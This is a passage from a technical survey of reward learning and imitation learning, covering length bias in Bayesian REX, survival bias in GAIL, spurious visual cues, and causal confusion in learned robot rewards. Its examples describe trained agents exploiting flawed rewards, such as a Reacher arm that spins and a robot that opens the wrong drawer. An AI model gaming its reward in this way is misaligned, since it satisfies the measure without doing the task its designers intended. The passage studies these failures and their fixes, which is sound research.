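A year later, a related group measured the same weakness in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020). The paper presented Bayesian REX, which produces many rewards that are plausible given the rankings instead of a single one. Each reward is a weighted sum of 64 learned features, and the program draws 200,000 sets of weights. For any policy, the researchers can then report the average predicted return across these rewards, along with the 5th percentile as a pessimistic estimate. The features can easily encode elapsed time, because one of the tasks used to train them is to predict how many steps separate two states in the same recording.

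The researchers tested the predictions in Beam Rider on four policies, A to D, taken from successive stages of training on the true reward. The predicted returns ranked these policies correctly. But the better policies also played longer games, so the researchers suspected that the learned reward might be giving a small reward for each step. They wrote a policy that never acts, which survives until the emulator stops the game. The last column of the table is the average predicted return divided by the number of steps.

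| Policy | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | True score | Steps | Predicted reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 | 1,372.6 | 0.012 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703.4 | 1,412.8 | 0.016 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,828.5 | 2,389.9 | 0.019 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 2,965.0 | 0.019 |
| Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 | 0.001 |

The do-nothing policy got the highest predicted return but a true score of zero. Its reward per step was about a nineteenth of D's, but its game lasted 34 times as long. Length also accounts for much of the apparently correct ranking of the other four policies. From A to D, the number of steps rose by a factor of 2.2, while the reward per step rose by a factor of about 1.6.

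The 5th percentile exposed the problem here. The do-nothing policy spends so long in unusual circumstances that small disagreements between the plausible rewards add up to enormous ones, which puts its 5th-percentile return far below A's. The same check was less reliable in Breakout. A policy that never releases the ball had an average predicted return of 41.2, against 13.9 for the best of the four training-stage policies, and its 5th percentile of 1.0 was higher than the weakest training-stage policy's 0.5. The best policy, with a true score of 401, had a 5th percentile of −370.2, so screening by this measure would have rejected it and kept the one that never releases the ball. Its 5th percentile was probably so low because it hit bricks that no demonstration had reached.

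The researchers corrected this by adding one recording of the idle policy, ranked below the twelve demonstrations, and one of the good policy, ranked above them. The idle policy's average predicted return fell from 41.2 to −5.0, and the good policy's 5th percentile rose to 289.1. Like adding the do-nothing recordings in D-REX, this fix takes little work but requires someone to think of the behaviour first.

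The researchers wrote these idle policies by hand, and the agents they trained on the learned rewards did not become idle. An agent trained on the average reward scored 5,504.7 in Beam Rider and 390.7 in Breakout. Discounting may partly explain this. Reinforcement learning usually counts later rewards for less, and with the common discount factor of 0.99, an endless stream of equal rewards is worth 100 times a single reward. By that measure, the do-nothing policy in Beam Rider is worth about 0.1 and policy D about 1.9, so an agent would have no reason to stop playing. The undiscounted total over 99,994 steps therefore exaggerates the incentive to idle during training, but the ranking error it shows still matters to anyone who uses a learned reward to choose between finished policies.

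### Hiding the end of an episode

All these cases depend on episodes that the agent can make longer or shorter. Christiano and colleagues removed that possibility because they had found that the conditions for ending an episode "encode information about the task even when the reward function is not observable". For example, in the standard version of several simulated robot tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over. An agent that receives any constant positive reward will then learn to stay upright, because falling ends the reward. An experiment in learning from human preferences could therefore appear to succeed even if the preferences had taught the agent nothing.

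They therefore replaced the robots' termination conditions with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, which the reward model had to learn from the labels. In Atari, the game still restarted after a loss, but the agent received no signal that a life or a game had ended, so its training was effectively one continuous episode. When a program supplied the labels, it counted the end of a game as a penalty in every game except Pong.

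A continuous episode also makes the undetermined constant harmless. If the agent cannot stop the rewards, adding 0.01 to each step raises every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

The drawback of continuous episodes is that the agent has less reason to avoid dying. In an ordinary episode with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns an average of r per step loses roughly 100r of future reward when it dies. In a continuous episode it loses almost nothing, since a new game starts at once, and only the learned penalty discourages it from dying.

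Ibarz and colleagues hid episode ends in the same way and saw the effect in Seaquest. The submarine has to surface periodically for air, but their agent never learned to do this in any version of the experiment. They attribute this to the removal of episode boundaries, since the agent could shoot more enemies by staying down and the extra points offset the small penalty for losing the game. With synthetic labels and demonstrations, the agent scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for the same learning algorithm with the true reward and an average of 74,374 for the human expert who recorded the demonstrations.

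The missing boundaries explain only part of this gap. Ibarz and colleagues add that preference labels did not capture how much more collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface is worth than shooting enemies. A label records only which clip is better, not by how much. The comparison with the true reward is also uneven, because the labels covered less than 1 percent of the agent's steps. Still, an agent that never surfaces cannot score well in Seaquest, however accurate the rest of its reward is.

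### Survival bias in adversarial imitation

In generative adversarial imitation learning, the formula that turns the classifier's output into a reward can favour long or short episodes before the classifier has learned anything. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) explained this bias in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* with an argument that depends only on the sign of the reward.

As before, D is the classifier's probability that a step came from the expert. After an episode ends, the agent receives no more reward, which is equivalent to a reward of zero at every later step.

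- With the reward −log(1 − D), every step earns a positive amount, because 1 − D is less than 1. Continuing always pays more than stopping, so the agent has a survival bonus.
- With the reward log D, every step costs something. Stopping is always better than continuing, so the agent tries to end the episode early.

Either bias can look like successful imitation if it happens to suit the task. The researchers trained an agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. They used the positive reward with an untrained classifier that gave 0.5 for everything, so the agent received a constant −log(0.5), about 0.69, at each step. With no demonstrations, the agent reached returns of about 1,000, around a third of the expert's, and did better than a network trained to copy the expert's actions. The constant reward from the opening example can therefore teach a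 fair amount of hopping, provided that falling ends the episode.

The same bonus does damage when the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues use an example with two ordinary states, 1 and 2, and a goal. The expert goes from 1 to 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. An ideal classifier comparing the two gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the step to the goal, and D = 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. In natural logarithms, the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are

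expert: 0.69 + 0.99 · 1.10 ≈ 1.78

loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 · 0.69 + 0.97 · 1.10 ≈ 2.44

The loop earns more reward than the behaviour it is supposed to imitate, because it repeats a step that resembles the expert's and collects the reward twice. The expert's route would earn more only if the reward for going from 1 to 2 were less than about 2 percent of the reward for reaching the goal, and here it is 63 percent.

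The reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative, does not solve the problem. Early in training the classifier easily recognises the agent's clumsy behaviour, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* replaces the assumed zero reward after an episode with a learned one. Each state gets an extra number, which is 0 during the episode and 1 after it, when all the other numbers are set to 0. The classifier trains on this "absorbing" state in both the expert's recordings and the agent's, so it can learn whether the expert ends episodes.

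In the example, suppose the absorbing state also earns 0.69 per step and the other rewards stay the same. The absorbing state's rewards are worth about 69 from the moment they start. The expert reaches that state after two steps and the looping policy after four, so the expert's total is about 69.7 and the looping policy's is about 69.0. In a task where the expert survives and the agent keeps failing, the absorbing state would appear mostly in the agent's recordings. The classifier would therefore give it a low reward, and ending the episode would no longer be attractive.

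Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block in as few frames as possible, or push one block up against another. People recorded 600 demonstrations using a virtual reality headset. With the positive reward and no treatment of absorbing states, the agent completely failed to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour. With the learned absorbing reward, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. The correction needs demonstrations that include the end of an episode, and it does not restrict what else the classifier may use to distinguish the demonstrations from the agent's own recordings.

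### Robot models that judge progress from video

Since 2024, several robotics groups have used models that watch a video of a task and estimate how much of it the robot has completed. Elapsed time is often part of the definition of the target these models predict. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of frame t in an expert video of T frames as t/T, which is 0 at the start and 1 when the task is done. A model that only counts frames makes no errors on expert videos, but it fails when the robot drops the object halfway through, because the count keeps rising.

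Ma and colleagues found this behaviour in vision-language models, large networks trained on images and text. They gave a model a task description and all the frames of a video in order, then asked what percentage of the task was complete at each frame. The answers tended to rise in a straight line for every video, often regardless of the task description or how well the robot had done. The researchers suggest that the shortcut comes from training on ordered video for captioning and question answering, which makes frame order a cue. It did not come from t/T labels, because nobody had trained the model on progress labels.

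Generative Value Learning shuffles a video's frames before giving them to the model. A frame's position in the input then carries no information about time, so the model has to rely on the frame's content. The first frame of the original video stays in place because many robot videos look just as plausible backwards. Without a known starting point, the model could not distinguish picking up a cup from putting it down.

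Shuffling also makes the researchers' score, Value-Order Correlation, meaningful. This score is the rank correlation between the predicted values and the true order of the frames, and runs from −1 to 1. If the frames were shown in order, a model could score 1 by counting them. With shuffled frames, a high score means the model has recovered the order from the images. Ma and colleagues computed the score for 1,000 robot videos, 20 from each of 50 datasets, after reducing each video to 30 frames. Most scores were strongly positive. They were also higher than those of LIV, an earlier model that compares single frames with the goal and so cannot use their order.

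A high score on expert videos does not prove that a model measures progress, because anything that changes steadily during a recording, such as a shadow moving across the table, would help to put the frames back in order. Poor videos are a better test. If a robot tries repeatedly, the frames look alike and the correct values go up and down, so a good model should get a low correlation. Ma and colleagues use the score this way to find low-quality recordings.

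*ReWiND* (2025) changes the training videos instead. It trains a reward model on demonstrations that are nearly all successful, in which progress always increases with time. To imitate failures, it plays a demonstration up to a random frame and then runs it backwards for a while. If the reversal starts just as the gripper closes on a cup, the video looks as if the robot grasped the cup and then dropped it.

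Suppose a video plays the first 60 frames of a 100-frame demonstration and then rewinds by 20. The video is now 80 frames long, but it ends on the scene from frame 40. A model that counts frames would put progress at 80 percent, while the scene shows the robot 40 percent of the way through. Rewound videos thus supply what successful demonstrations lack, examples of progress falling as time passes, without anyone having to record a failure.

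Generative Value Learning takes the whole video as input, which works for sorting recordings or detecting success afterwards. The reward model in *ReWiND* uses only the frames up to the present, so it can reward a robot while the robot is still acting. The artificial failures in *ReWiND* all look like successes in reverse. A dropped cup resembles a grasp played backwards, but a cup that shatters or spills does not, and a model trained on rewound video may have learned little about those cases.

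## Rewards learned by telling demonstrations from the agent's own behaviour

In adversarial imitation, the formula that converts the classifier's output into a reward causes survival bias. A separate problem can arise when the classifier's input contains differences between the expert's recordings and the agent's that are unrelated to the task.

### From classifier to reward

Ho and Ermon's method, known as GAIL, alternates between training the classifier and training the policy. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes GAIL as a way to address covariate shift, because the agent practises in the environment and receives more reward when it returns to situations the expert encountered.

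D(s) is again the classifier's probability that a frame s came from the expert. In the version that uses only states, the classifier maximises

(average of log D(s) over expert frames) + (average of log(1 − D(s)) over agent frames)

If a frame makes up a share p_E of the expert's recordings and p_A of the agent's, the discriminator's best possible output is D = p_E / (p_E + p_A). With the common reward −log(1 − D), a frame three times as frequent in the expert's data has D = 0.75 and earns 1.39. A frame equally frequent in both earns 0.69, and one three times as frequent in the agent's data earns 0.29. The agent therefore earns more by producing frames that are more common in the expert's data than in its own. When the two sets of recordings match, every frame earns 0.69, so the reward no longer favours one frame over another.

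### A difference in the lighting

If the demonstrations take place in daylight but the agent trains under a lamp, the best classifier outputs 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every agent frame. The agent's reward is then −log(1 − 0) = 0 whatever it does, so a perfect grasp gets no more reward than a miss. A different background, robot arm or starting position has the same effect if it completely separates expert frames from agent frames.

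A partial difference also weakens the reward. Suppose good grasps are four times as frequent in the expert's data as in the agent's, misses are four times as frequent in the agent's data, and one kind of lighting is a hundred times as frequent in the agent's data, whether or not the grasp succeeds.

| Agent's frame | Reward, same lighting | Reward, different lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Good grasp | 1.61 | 0.039 |
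| Miss | 0.22 | 0.002 |

The good grasp still earns more, but the gap is about 38 times smaller. Rescaling the rewards could restore the gap if the classifier had learned to recognise good grasps. It may not have, because a classifier learns from its errors. On an agent's frame, the size of the correction is proportional to D, so once the lighting has pushed D close to zero, the classifier learns little about grasps from that frame.

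Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that the problem gets worse as the agent improves. At first the classifier can tell the agent's recordings from the expert's by the agent's clumsiness or by an irrelevant difference. Once the agent behaves like the expert, only the irrelevant difference remains, so the classifier relies on it more, and the agent's performance can then decline. They contrast this with image generation, where the same adversarial method has worked well. An image generator controls every pixel the classifier receives, but a robot cannot change the room's brightness or the blocks' starting positions.

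A classifier that relies on the lighting mostly leaves the agent without a goal, whereas a reward model that reads the score display can lead it to pursue the wrong one. If the agent can influence the irrelevant difference, however, it also earns reward for copying that feature of the demonstrations.

### Irrelevant blocks and a darker gripper

Żołna and colleagues tested this on two simulated robot arms, a Jaco and a Sawyer. For each task, people recorded 100 demonstrations by operating the arm with a handheld controller. The true reward, used only to evaluate the imitation agents, was 1 for every step on which the task was complete. Episodes lasted 200 steps, so the figures below are returns out of 200, not success rates.

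Ordinary GAIL failed on all four main tasks (lifting a block, stacking blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block), even though the researchers had not introduced any difference between the expert's setting and the agent's. They concluded that the classifier had found less obvious cues, such as the positions of irrelevant objects.

In one experiment, the lifting task included two extra blocks. The classifier reached perfect accuracy by memorising the initial block positions in all 100 demonstrations and attributing frames with any other arrangement to the agent. General penalties against overfitting cannot fully prevent this, because the classifier has to locate the block the robot should lift, and these penalties do not distinguish that block from the others.

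Two experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers started the agent's training episodes with block positions copied from the demonstrations, so the positions no longer revealed the source, and GAIL did much better. In the other, they tested the classifier on 25 new demonstrations. Its outputs were near 1 for the demonstrations it had trained on but below 0.5 for the new ones, which means it classified the new demonstrations as the agent's behaviour.

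Their method, TRAIL, forces the classifier to ignore differences that are already visible before the task begins. It takes the first ten frames of expert and agent episodes, when the robot has done little or nothing towards the task. If the classifier can separate these early frames, it must be using something irrelevant. Writing G for the GAIL objective above, TRAIL maximises

G(expert frames, agent frames) − c · G(early expert frames, early agent frames)

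where c is 1 if the classifier's accuracy on the early frames is at least one half, and 0 otherwise. While c is 1, training pushes the classifier to do worse on the early frames. It stops pushing when accuracy falls below one half, since otherwise the classifier might learn to give reversed answers.

TRAIL also ends a training episode early if the classifier's output stays above the episode's median for ten consecutive steps. This keeps successful behaviour rare in the agent's data, so the classifier can still treat success as a sign of the expert. The researchers gave GAIL the same early stopping to isolate the effect of the constraint. The table shows the best average return in the first 12 hours of training. Data augmentation here means randomly changing the brightness, contrast, position and other properties of the images.

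| Task | Augmentation | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lift | No | 115 | 165 |
| Lift with two extra blocks | Yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lift with two extra blocks | No | 5 | 10 |

With augmentation, the constraint made little difference in the plain task but raised the return from about 30 to about 180 when there were extra blocks. The constraint was not enough by itself, since TRAIL without augmentation reached only about 10 with the extra blocks. TRAIL matched the expert on the four main tasks, while GAIL with early stopping did worse on each and failed completely at insertion.

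In another test, the researchers changed the gripper from light to dark between the expert's recordings and the agent's, to imitate the wear that changes a real robot's appearance. GAIL's performance fell despite the random changes in brightness. TRAIL still solved the lifting task and did better than the expert.

To measure what an agent can learn from a classifier that relies entirely on the source of a frame, they also gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every agent frame a reward of 0. The agent still reached about half of TRAIL's return on plain lifting, but its return was less than 5 with the extra blocks. It could learn something because the memory from which the policy trained also contained the demonstrations. Partial success at imitation therefore does not prove that the classifier has learned anything about the task.

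Early frames work as a constraint only if they show the irrelevant difference but not the relevant one. Gripper colour and block positions are visible from the start, but a shadow that moves during the recording, or a pause while the operator adjusts the controller, may appear too late. Żołna and colleagues found that 1 to 20 early frames worked well and that results gradually got worse beyond 20, probably because later frames show some of the task. Recording a random policy in both settings worked about as well, but it requires access to the place where the expert made the demonstrations.

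### Choosing what the classifier can use

Designers can also restrict the classifier's input. Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2024), in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning*, address differences in lighting and background between the expert's videos and the agent's. They train an encoder, a network that turns images into a short list of numbers, to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same frames. The classifier then receives only these numbers. The designer must anticipate whether the lighting or the background will change and choose alterations to suit. Unlike Żołna and colleagues, they found that altering the images during the classifier's own training made performance worse. Their encoder had already trained on altered images, which may explain the disagreement.

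The same reasoning applies outside robotics. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trains a classifier on eight measurements of a language model's responses, including helpfulness, topic and length, and uses log D as the reward. The classifier can use only these measurements, but it can still rely on length if the human responses are longer or shorter than the model's.

Classifier accuracy is a poor guide to whether the reward is useful. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) applies GAIL to a table-top game played with a peg and a ball. The agent played badly even though the classifier was right only 55 to 60 percent of the time, which could suggest that the agent's play had become hard to distinguish from the expert's. The accuracy may have been low partly because the researchers paused the classifier's training depending on how accurate it was. When they tested the classifier directly,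 its output rose consistently as the peg got closer to the ball, but only over a narrow range, so the reward was weak. They add that the classifier may have separated the recordings by the size of the actions alone.

### Poor results on Atari

Adversarial imitation did badly in early Atari experiments, but the researchers who ran them did not trace the failures to spurious cues. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, used a variant called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Its classifier has the form

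D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

where f is the learned reward for an action and π is the probability that the current policy chooses that action. Because the formula accounts for the policy separately, f can serve as a reward in its own right.

With eight demonstrations from a trained agent, the basic method never beat random play on Atari. Tucker and colleagues then trained the classifier on more of the agent's past play, kept the scale of the reward steady and, in some runs, compressed the images first. These changes brought the agent close to expert level in Catcher, a simple game of catching falling blocks. In Enduro, the agent learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars, and it scored far below the expert's score of more than 400.

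Tucker and colleagues blamed unstable training and an overfitted classifier. A classifier that had not overfitted should have misclassified half of the same expert's unseen play, but theirs misclassified more. Żołna and colleagues ran a similar test with 25 new demonstrations, and they also identified the detail that their classifier had memorised, which Tucker and colleagues did not. Overfitting was not the only problem, because in Enduro, compressing the images reduced overfitting more than adding data did, but adding data improved the policy more.

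Brown and colleagues compared T-REX with GAIL. They gave GAIL ten demonstrations per game, all from the version of the player that had produced the best demonstration given to T-REX.

| Game | Average T-REX demonstration | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686.0 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 0.28 |
| Hero | 6,742.0 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 627 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 373.3 | 0 |
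| Space Invaders | 332.9 | 370.2 |

GAIL beat the average demonstration only in Space Invaders. The other comparison method, which copies the demonstrator's behaviour without a classifier, fell below the average in all eight games. Weak demonstrations and the difficulty of imitation in Atari may therefore account for much of GAIL's result. The researchers had tuned GAIL on expert play in Breakout and Pong, and found it very sensitive to poor demonstrations.

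### Automatic preference labels

Ibarz and colleagues automatically rank demonstration clips above clips from the agent's early play, and these labels also favour whatever resembles the demonstrations. Each of the 1,000 clips in the first 500 comparisons gave one automatic label, while the full schedule had 6,800 ordinary synthetic labels.

The extra automatic labels helped in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent rarely finds points by chance. In Private Eye, ordinary preference labels seriously damaged performance unless the automatic ones were added. The automatic labels made no significant difference in most other games. They hurt performance in Breakout because they ranked the demonstrations above the agent's own play, even though the demonstrations were poor. The expert averaged 38 points and never used the highest-scoring strategy, which is to send the ball through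 a gap in the bricks so that it bounces behind the wall.

Ibarz and colleagues note that the method is closely related to GAIL, and in principle it allows the same shortcut. If some visible detail occurs only in demonstrations, as in the accident with mismatched score masks, a reward model could add 0.2 to every frame that contains it. Over a 25-step clip the bonus adds up to 5, enough to predict the automatic label with probability 0.993. The model would then learn almost nothing about good play from the 1,000 labels.

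Ordinary comparisons reduce this problem because both clips come from the agent. A detail found only in demonstrations cannot predict which one is preferred, so the model has to use something else. Automatic labels made up two thirds of the data at the start but only about 13 percent by the end. They also covered only the agent's early play, so, unlike GAIL's classifier, they did not keep ranking demonstrations above the agent after it had caught up.

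Comparing two demonstration clips would also remove the shortcut, since both have the same source. Ibarz and colleagues added such comparisons to cover more situations and saw no change in performance. They did not test whether the reward model was using the source of the clips, so this result does not show whether the comparisons would prevent that.

### Classifiers of success and failure

A classifier can instead learn to separate successful behaviour from failures. If both come from the same robot in the same room, the classifier can't use differences in lighting or equipment to tell them apart, but it can still associate failure with something that didn't cause it.

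In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained a real robot arm to take a book from a shelf. The robot was supposed to pull the book out horizontally if it stood alone, but vertically if another book lay on top, so that the upper book did not fall. The 120 demonstrations were unevenly divided between two backgrounds.

| Demonstrations | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Book alone, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
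| Book on top, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

A policy that copied these demonstrations succeeded in 44 percent of 25 tests, all with a white background. It often pulled horizontally even when a book was on top. The researchers then applied Demo-SCORE, an existing method that trains a classifier on successful and failed attempts and discards the demonstrations that look most like failures. The classifier appeared to associate failure with the stacked book, although the white background was the cause.

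This error is understandable because the test background was white in both successes and failures, so it could not help to separate them, whereas a stacked book was a good predictor of failure. Discarding demonstrations with a stacked book would remove examples of the vertical pull and strengthen the link between white backgrounds and horizontal pulling. Agia and colleagues instead filtered the data by estimating how much each demonstration had contributed to the policy's successes and failures, after which the policy succeeded in 84 percent of tests. Demo-SCORE's classifier was used to choose training data, not to reward a policy, and the evidence about what it relied on is tentative. If it had served as a reward, it could have penalised the robot whenever a stacked book was present, however well the robot handled the book.

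More recently, in *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on rewards from Robometer, a model that takes camera images and an instruction and estimates the probability that the robot has succeeded. The instruction was to open the middle drawer. In simulation, this training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2 percent, but it also raised the rate of failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1 percent. Training on the simulator's measure of completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

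Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all attempts. Most failed attempts barely moved anything, so opening the wrong drawer scored far above the typical attempt, and training made this mistake more common. The model had learned to recognise a drawer opening but not to tell which drawer the instruction meant. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, the model still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

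An ordinary accuracy check hides this. Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time, because most failures were easy to recognise. The figure was 54 percent, close to guessing, when only wrong-drawer failures were counted. The published training recipe for Robometer also ends an episode when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In one set of attempts, 89 percent of wrong-drawer failures passed this threshold, but only 73 percent of successes did.

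Luo and colleagues removed the cue by editing the scene. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, re-rendered the images and gave them to Robometer. An attempt that had opened only the upper drawer then looked as if nothing had moved. They tested the resulting policies on a real robot, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

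| Training reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failure |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Robometer on edited images | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| Simulator's measure of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Editing the images kept the gain in success and removed most of the increase in wrong-drawer failures. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, did not work because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. The edited images need no labels, but they require training in a simulator, where a program can move a drawer back without affecting the rest of the scene.

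## Distractor features and half-learned features in simulated robots

Robometer receives camera images, so researchers have to infer which cue it uses. A simulator can instead provide a robot's state as a list of numbers, such as joint angles, speeds and distances. Each number has a known meaning, and the formula for the true reward shows which ones matter. Researchers can then delete the others, called distractor features, from the reward model's input and see whether the policy improves.

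Tien, He and colleagues studied three robot tasks this way in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). The main results are in their expanded version, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023).

### The tasks and the training data

In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target on a flat surface. The true reward at each step is

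R = −(distance from fingertip to target) − (size of the torques)²

where the torques are the turning forces that the policy applies at the joints.

The other two tasks come from *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), a simulator of care robots. In Feeding, a robot arm carries small spheres representing food on a spoon to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, it holds a small tool, reaches for a random point on the person's right arm and scratches it with small motions, using less than 10 newtons of force. Both true rewards favour being close to the target and completing the task, and both penalise large actions. They also include a score for how well the robot's behaviour matches the person's preferences. In Feeding, for example, the robot loses reward for moving fast, for pressing on the person anywhere but the mouth and, most heavily, for spilling food on them or delivering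 it at high speed.

Tien and colleagues sorted every input of the reward model into causal and distractor features.

| Task | Causal inputs | Distractor inputs | Examples of distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 5 | 8 | Joint angles, joint speeds, position of the target |
| Feeding | 19 | 21 | Joint angles, position and tilt of the head |
| Itch Scratching | 19 | 23 | Joint angles, positions of the person's elbow and wrist |

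In Reacher, the target's position is a distractor because the true reward depends only on the offset between fingertip and target, which is a separate input.

The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then made it act at random for 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of its steps to produce both good and bad behaviour. The largest training set contained all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 trajectories, and the test set contained all 1,770 possible pairs of another 60. The synthetic labels had no errors.

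The reward model was a small network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. Training stopped once the loss on a validation set had not improved for ten passes through the data. The researchers then trained a policy on the frozen reward model, using PPO for the two care tasks and soft actor-critic for Reacher. They repeated everything three times and averaged the results.

### Accurate rankings and poor policies

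The table gives results for the largest training set. Test accuracy is the share of unseen pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. The last two columns give the total reward the model assigns to each policy. The reward scale is arbitrary, so these totals are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Model's rating of the first policy | Model's rating of the second policy |
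|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns rule out a failure of policy training. In Feeding, the reward model gives 277 to a policy that fails two times in five and 124 to one that almost always succeeds. A longer run or a better algorithm would search for behaviour that scores above 277, so neither would favour the good policy. Another policy might score above 277 and also feed the person well, but the model still ranks these two in the wrong order, and better policy training cannot correct that.

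The way the researchers made the pairs helps explain the high accuracy. If each of the six noise levels supplied the same number of trajectories, about five pairs in six compare different levels, and the less random trajectory is usually better. A reward model can rank most of those pairs correctly by detecting any sign of clumsiness. But the test pairs contain nothing like the final behaviour of a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which isn't a clumsy version of the expert.

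The noisy trajectories do not seem to explain the failures. In Reacher, the researchers compared them with recordings from successive stages of an agent's training, the kind of demonstrations used for T-REX. The noisy trajectories led to policies that were as good or better. In the first version of the study, the researchers also tried demonstrations by people who were deliberately teaching the task. With these, the model needed fewer examples, but causal confusion still occurred.

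### A small reward for speed in Reacher

The trained Reacher arm folds up and spins instead of reaching for the target. Its true return is −42.7, compared with −5.6 for the policy trained on the true reward.

Joint speed is a distractor, but in the training data it had a slight positive correlation with the true reward. A gradient saliency map showed that the model had learned a slight positive weight for the speed of each joint. Such a weight hardly matters at ordinary speeds. Suppose the model subtracts 1 for each unit of distance and adds 0.01 for each unit of speed. If speeds in the training data differ by 5 units, the difference changes the reward by 0.05 per step, which will reverse few comparisons. But an arm spinning at 200 units gets 2 per step from the speed term. If the fingertip can never be more than half a unit from the target, reaching it adds at most 0.5 per step, less than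 spinning does.

The model also scored the torques incorrectly, although they are causal features. The true reward penalises torque at both joints, but the model penalised it only at the joint that drives the spin and rewarded it at the other on nearly every step. The arm spun anyway, so the reward for speed evidently outweighed the penalty on the driving joint's torque. Folding probably helped, since a compact arm is easier to spin.

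Tien and colleagues took the idea of adding noise from the D-REX paper. In that paper, Brown and colleagues argue that noise also helps to select features, because a feature that is equally common at all noise levels probably has no effect on the true reward, so the model can ignore it. This argument is sound for features such as the colour of the table, but random actions change how an arm moves, so joint speed can differ between noise levels without affecting the true reward.

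### A difference in place of a distance in Feeding

The Feeding robot moves the spoon towards the person's face, then past it and behind the head. The misleading input here is causal. The reward model receives the offset between spoon and mouth as three signed numbers, one for each axis. The true reward depends on the distance, which is never negative, but the model learned to reward one of the signed numbers directly.

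Let d be the spoon's position minus the mouth's position, in metres, along a single line through the mouth. d is negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward for closeness is −|d|, and the learned reward is d.

| Position of the spoon | d | True reward, −\|d\| | Learned reward, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 10 cm in front | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
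| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 cm behind | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

The learned and true reward formulas are identical when d is negative, so comparisons made in front of the face can't distinguish them. They differ only behind the mouth, where d is positive. A robot that holds the spoon at d = +0.3 for 100 steps gets a learned reward of 30 and a true reward of −30, whereas holding it at the mouth earns 0 under both.

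The saliency map matches this account. The learned reward rises at a nearly constant rate as the spoon moves in that direction, and it keeps rising behind the head, where a correct reward would start to fall. The network could represent a distance, since two hidden units are enough for −|d|, one for each side of the mouth. But examples from one side provide almost no information about what the model should do on the other.

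Reacher also supplies signed offsets, but its arm did not fail in this way, probably because the target can lie in any direction from the fingertip, so the training data include both signs. In Feeding, the robot always approaches from the front.

This behaviour could still produce the 60 percent success rate if the spoon often delivers food on its way past. The average true return was −27.4, far below the good policy's 128.9, so the robot must also have incurred heavy penalties. In the first version of the study, Tien and colleagues observed another shortcut in the same task. Successful feeding involves touching the mouth with a little force, while failed attempts may not touch the person at all. The model often rewarded any contact, and the robot then pressed against the person's head or torso, which the true reward penalises.

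The evidence from Feeding is weaker than that from the other two tasks, because reward learning does not always fail on it. In a separate experiment in the expanded version, a Feeding policy trained on learned rewards succeeded 97.3 percent of the time when the reward model received all the causal features as input, as it did in the main experiment. Some difference in the set-up, such as network size, may account for the gap between this result and the main experiment's 60 percent.

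### A scratch that depends on several inputs at once

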